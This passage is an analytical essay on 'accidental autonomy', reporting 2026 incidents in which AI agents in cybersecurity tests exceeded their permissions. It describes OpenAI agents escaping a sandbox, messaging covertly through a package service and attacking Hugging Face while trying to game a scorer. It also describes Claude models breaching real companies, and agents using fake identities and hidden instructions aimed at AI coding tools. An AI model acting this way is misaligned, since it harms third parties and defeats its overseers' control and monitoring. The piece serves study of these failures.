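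A victim may have a good claim but be unable to prove it. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that AI agents create long, branching and partly opaque causal chains that courts will struggle to follow. One example is a personal agent that remembers earlier sessions and sends messages on its user's behalf. In a law review article, Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well against agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and on a huge scale.

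Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could respond by drawing unfavourable conclusions about defendants who control a system but can't explain what it did. The European Commission proposed a related rule, since withdrawn, under which courts would in some cases have presumed that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise.

Proof may be especially hard when the autonomy was accidental. Lee and colleagues advise organisations to keep records of what they allowed an AI system to do, how they tested it and who had to approve its actions. An organisation that hasn't noticed that a machine is making decisions has no particular reason to keep such records.

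## AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

People usually want an AI agent because it acts alone, so agents test the idea of accidental autonomy differently from MCAS or the benefits program, whose independence people had overlooked. The news agency Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly used an agent this year to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the gym permitted, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. Presumably he had not authorized it to decide who should lose a place.

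In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed similar incidents on a larger scale, in which some of the agents they had given hacking exercises went on to act against real companies or people. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files the first of these incidents on his blog under "accidental-cyberattacks". The term "accidental autonomy" would instead refer to how the agents came to be in a position to make the attacks.

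### Whether the extent of autonomy can be accidental

Researchers have ranked agents by autonomy in at least two ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, ranks them by the user's role. At the lowest level the user operates the agent, and at higher levels the user collaborates with it, advises it, approves its actions or only observes. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does, up to a model that writes and runs its own code, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risk to people.

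Neither scale fully captures what went wrong at the gym. An unsupervised agent might have access only to a single spreadsheet, while one that needs approval at every step might have access to a company's bank accounts. The relevant limit is the agent's *authorised scope*, the actions and resources its operator meant to allow. An agent's autonomy would be accidental in extent if it made important decisions outside that scope, nobody effectively controlled those decisions, and nobody had chosen to let this happen.

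Exceeding intended limits isn't enough by itself to count as accidental autonomy, as the Knight Capital case showed. Knight's order router sent far too many orders, but sending orders was its job. The gym agent made a different kind of decision when it took away a stranger's reservation.

Agents are more likely than older software to cross from one kind of decision to another, because their makers deliberately leave the steps open. A user who tells an agent "Get me into the class" lets it choose the means, and someone has to decide which means are off limits. Perhaps nobody does, or perhaps somebody does but wrongly believes the limit is enforced. Either way, a person asked the day before whether the agent could make that kind of decision unchecked would have said no and been wrong. The extent of an agent's autonomy can therefore sensibly be called accidental, although people will sometimes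 disagree about where one kind of decision ends and another begins.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and the company's own systems. They could get software packages through a shared internal service. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that are in the versions its customers use.

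The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. They found that the instructions clearly told each agent that it was allowed to use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used anything else.

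Some of the tasks were impossible, and according to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages on the package service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of them reached the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

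Most of these agents hoped to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that a program would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. No such program existed, so they could have had full marks by handing the answers in. ("Believed" and similar verbs here refer to the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, and imply nothing about whether they have minds.)

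People noticed parts of this at different times, as OpenAI's report shows.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the package service | An alert led staff to the test, and they advised that it need not stop |
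| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents took the service down | Staff found the intrusion, closed the route they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
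| 19–20 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert about this led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |

Hugging Face therefore detected the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

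### Misaligned agents and failed security

OpenAI's agents fit the definition of a *misaligned* system well, because they pursued something their makers did not intend. Transcripts read by Wijk and colleagues suggest that some agents knew they were exceeding their permissions, although Fortune (2026) had suggested a few weeks earlier, in July, that the models might not even have considered their work cheating. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The investigators found only one agent that declined to take part for ethical reasons. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

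The details are in some doubt. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of them. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. But OpenAI also describes the actions as misaligned with the assigned tasks, and a company has little reason to exaggerate that.

OpenAI also found that its training had encouraged this behaviour, though nobody had chosen to teach it to the agents. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the hidden original and was rewarded for it. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on.

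The incident was also a security failure. OpenAI concedes that its controls were insufficient, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Misalignment helps explain why the agents tried to get out, and poor security explains why they succeeded. Either better-behaved agents or a stronger sandbox might have prevented the escape.

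The faulty test only partly explains the agents' behavior. Its impossible tasks mattered a great deal, since they made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also reports that agents were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions have, by a factor of more than 100 in one comparison. But OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents in this test, and their instructions ruled out what they did. The test's flaws could have tempted the agents to cheat without being the reason they broke into another organization's systems.

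The term "accidental autonomy" fits the events of May better than those of July. In early May, OpenAI would presumably have said, wrongly, that its agents couldn't reach outside systems without permission. By 7 July, some of its staff had seen agents do this, and others had found an intruder's account on the package service. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, and its report says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't appreciate what the messages between agents meant. Still, OpenAI had at least partly chosen to run the risk, as Boeing and the regulators had between the two 737 MAX crashes.

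In the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but it did not know it had reason to. The agents wrote plainly that they were acting out of scope, but nobody was reading what they wrote. OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning mostly when staff used them for coding, not during research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

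### Claude and three real companies

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reports that in six of those runs a version of its Claude model gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

The authorised task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent has to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

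In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It took passwords and similar credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

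The remaining run used a model that Anthropic had built for internal research. The model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real and unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it had reached by the time it published had not detected the intrusions.

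Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, though it admits that the distinction isn't sharp. The company is judging its own product, and it was discussing an outside review with METR. But the facts mostly support its view. The models didn't break through any barrier to reach the internet, and for most of the time they did what Anthropic had asked in what they took to be a simulation. The exception is Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company and carried on. The false briefing doesn't fully explain that behaviour, although it may have made it easier to suppose that the company was part of the simulation.

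This is the clearest example of accidental autonomy among the three. The agents in effect chose which companies to attack, nobody was watching, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the agents could do it. Both routes to accidental extent were present: nobody had settled where the agents were allowed to look, and everyone relied on a barrier that didn't exist.

The incidents can be described just as accurately as misconfigured tests, since the misconfiguration led Claude to exceed its permissions. Both descriptions are useful because an engineer looking only for the open connection might have left Claude's instructions unchanged. Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents, but it wouldn't have added the limits missing from those instructions. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had clearly explained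 which systems were in scope.

A week later, according to Anadolu, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also breached another company's systems during a test by Irregular.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an incident in its own testing at about the same time. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using several models. In 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers traced them to "a few connected behaviors" rather than 19 separate cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

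In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by deceiving its maintainers. Agents also sent misleading emails and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools. None of the attempts succeeded, and the Institute knows of no real-world harm.

The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. The Institute contained it within about an hour of discovering it and made it public on 4 August. The Institute responded much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did, though the agents may have been active for days before anyone noticed.

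Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and that the agents never broke out of their sandboxes. The internet connection was intentional, unlike in Anthropic's misconfigured test. The Institute declared a security incident, but it's hard to call this a security failure in the usual sense because the agents didn't breach any barrier. Arguably, the failure was the lack of a barrier between the agents and the public.

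Misalignment is a better description, but how much better depends on whether the model understood that the people were real. The Institute writes in its technical paper, which Willison quotes, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model mistook them for characters in an exercise, it made much the same error as it did in Anthropic's test. The Decoder reports that the Institute saw the deception as a by-product of agents doing what they were told. That is compatible with misalignment, because an agent can use deception as a means without having it as a goal.

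The Institute's incident is weaker evidence of accidental autonomy than Anthropic's tests. The staff might have known beforehand that an agent could email strangers under a false name but assumed that it wouldn't. If so, they knowingly gave the agents that ability and misjudged how the agents would use it, which is risky delegation. The autonomy was accidental only if nobody had considered the possibility, or if staff believed they could stop such a message before it was sent.

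### Whether the agents went rogue

Little in these cases suggests that AI systems turned against people for purposes of their own, as the word "rogue" implies. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that such incidents show an alignment problem but cautioned against treating every one as evidence of rogue AI. He is also suspicious of how AI companies present them, because stories about powerful systems can attract investment and influence regulation.

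In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a machine with general intelligence that still carries out a command after the command has become absurd. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. A person whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether they make sense. Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders" because they think the models continue whatever story they are in and can't question it from outside. On their view, what looks like rebellion would be a limit on the model's intelligence.

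Mythos 5 fits Archer and Suhendra's theory well, since it treated even the correct date as proof that its surroundings were staged. So do the OpenAI agents that spent days trying to deceive a scorer whose existence they had wrongly inferred from a research paper. Anthropic's internal model is harder to reconcile with it, because that model revised its understanding of the situation and stopped. One of OpenAI's agents also vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, judging that this would be social engineering. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these models were merely continuing a different story, but then it's difficult to see what behaviour would count against the theory.

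They accept that these systems pose risks. Even if they are right that the systems, like a boiler controller, can't step back from their plans, people can still lose control of them, because accidental autonomy doesn't require a machine to have purposes, let alone to question them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier is more worried about the incidents than Thickstun, though the two describe the behaviour in much the same way. Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, and he told Anadolu that the AI does what you want in a way you didn't want. He doesn't think the agents are trying to be malicious. He thinks similar reports from other testers made it harder to believe that the Hugging Face story was a marketing gimmick, as some people had suspected.

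The Institute is his best evidence because it doesn't sell models. It said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. One of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

Schneier's remark that "it's happening everywhere" goes too far. The three main cases all come from hacking exercises in which the testers had deliberately removed safeguards. They also overlap, with Mythos 5 appearing in both Anthropic's case and the Institute's, and GPT-5.6 Sol in both OpenAI's and the Institute's. The gym booking comes from ordinary life but is much less well documented.

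In *Natural pacing through human accountability*, Mathias Biilmann (2026) of the software company Netlify objects to naming the agents as the actors in these incidents. He points out that reports have titles about what "agents" did, and asks why nobody writes of "OpenAI's cyberattack on Hugging Face". He notes that large teams of people planned and paid for the training. If Netlify's staff attacked a competitor, even unintentionally, he would find it hard to blame the company's computers.

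The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation give this some support. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, nearly all of them about the models and their behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. Their report contains far more about what the agents wrote on 27 June and afterwards than about why staff let the test continue that day. OpenAI's report covers that decision in one sentence.

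Biilmann also expects accidents to slow the industry down without special rules, provided that people hold companies accountable for them, because unreliable and harmful software loses its value. But customers and courts can react only to accidents they know about. Anthropic's earliest incidents stayed hidden for about three months, and were found only because the company looked for them.

### Reasonable steps that add up

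In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato expects people to lose control gradually, and his explanation doesn't require a rogue machine or a reckless company. An agent does a narrow task well, so its users give it more tools, and they supervise it less as it becomes more reliable. Each delegation can be reasonable, but as they add up, people keep formal authority while losing effective control.

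OpenAI's decisions before the attack fit this quite well. It gave agents a package service so they could work without direct internet access, and shared login details so they could use the service. It removed safeguards and allowed very long runs to measure the models' full abilities. Each choice had a sensible purpose. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", which is very close to what Faulkner and Nicholson called additionality.

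The events at OpenAI do not fit Fortunato's account perfectly, because he mainly describes how a society might hand over its work. They took about two months and happened inside a test, and at least one important step, letting the June run continue after an alert, looks unreasonable in hindsight. The benefits office matches his account more closely, but it is invented.

He also argues that regulators examine models one at a time, as they once examined individual banks and overlooked the financial system. The message board is evidence for his view, because testing a single agent would have missed how the agents cooperated. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest.

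These events also complicate the claim by Feng and colleagues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. OpenAI decided that its agents should work without human approval, and for how long, but not that they should have unrestricted internet access. They gained that access because they were capable enough to get past the controls, so their greater capability gave them autonomy that nobody had designed. Anthropic's agents didn't need that skill because the connection was already open. Feng and colleagues could fairly answer that they are describing how developers *should* set an agent's autonomy, and that these developers did it badly.

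There is better support for the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that risk rises as people cede more control. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason. But control isn't the only factor. In Anthropic's incidents, all the models had been given the same freedom by mistake, and only one stopped when it learned that its target was real. (Anthropic acknowledges that six runs are too few to show that newer models behave better.) Users also can't weigh the risk of ceding control if they don't know how much they have ceded, and Anthropic thought it was giving its agents control only within a simulation.

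OpenAI has since tried to limit its agents to the autonomy it intended. It has reduced their network access and is extending automatic monitoring of their written reasoning to all work in which models use tools. When a monitor flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A response within an hour would be much faster than the one in July, which took about a week, but an hour is still a long time for agents like these. About 100 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face in a single hour on the morning of 11 July.
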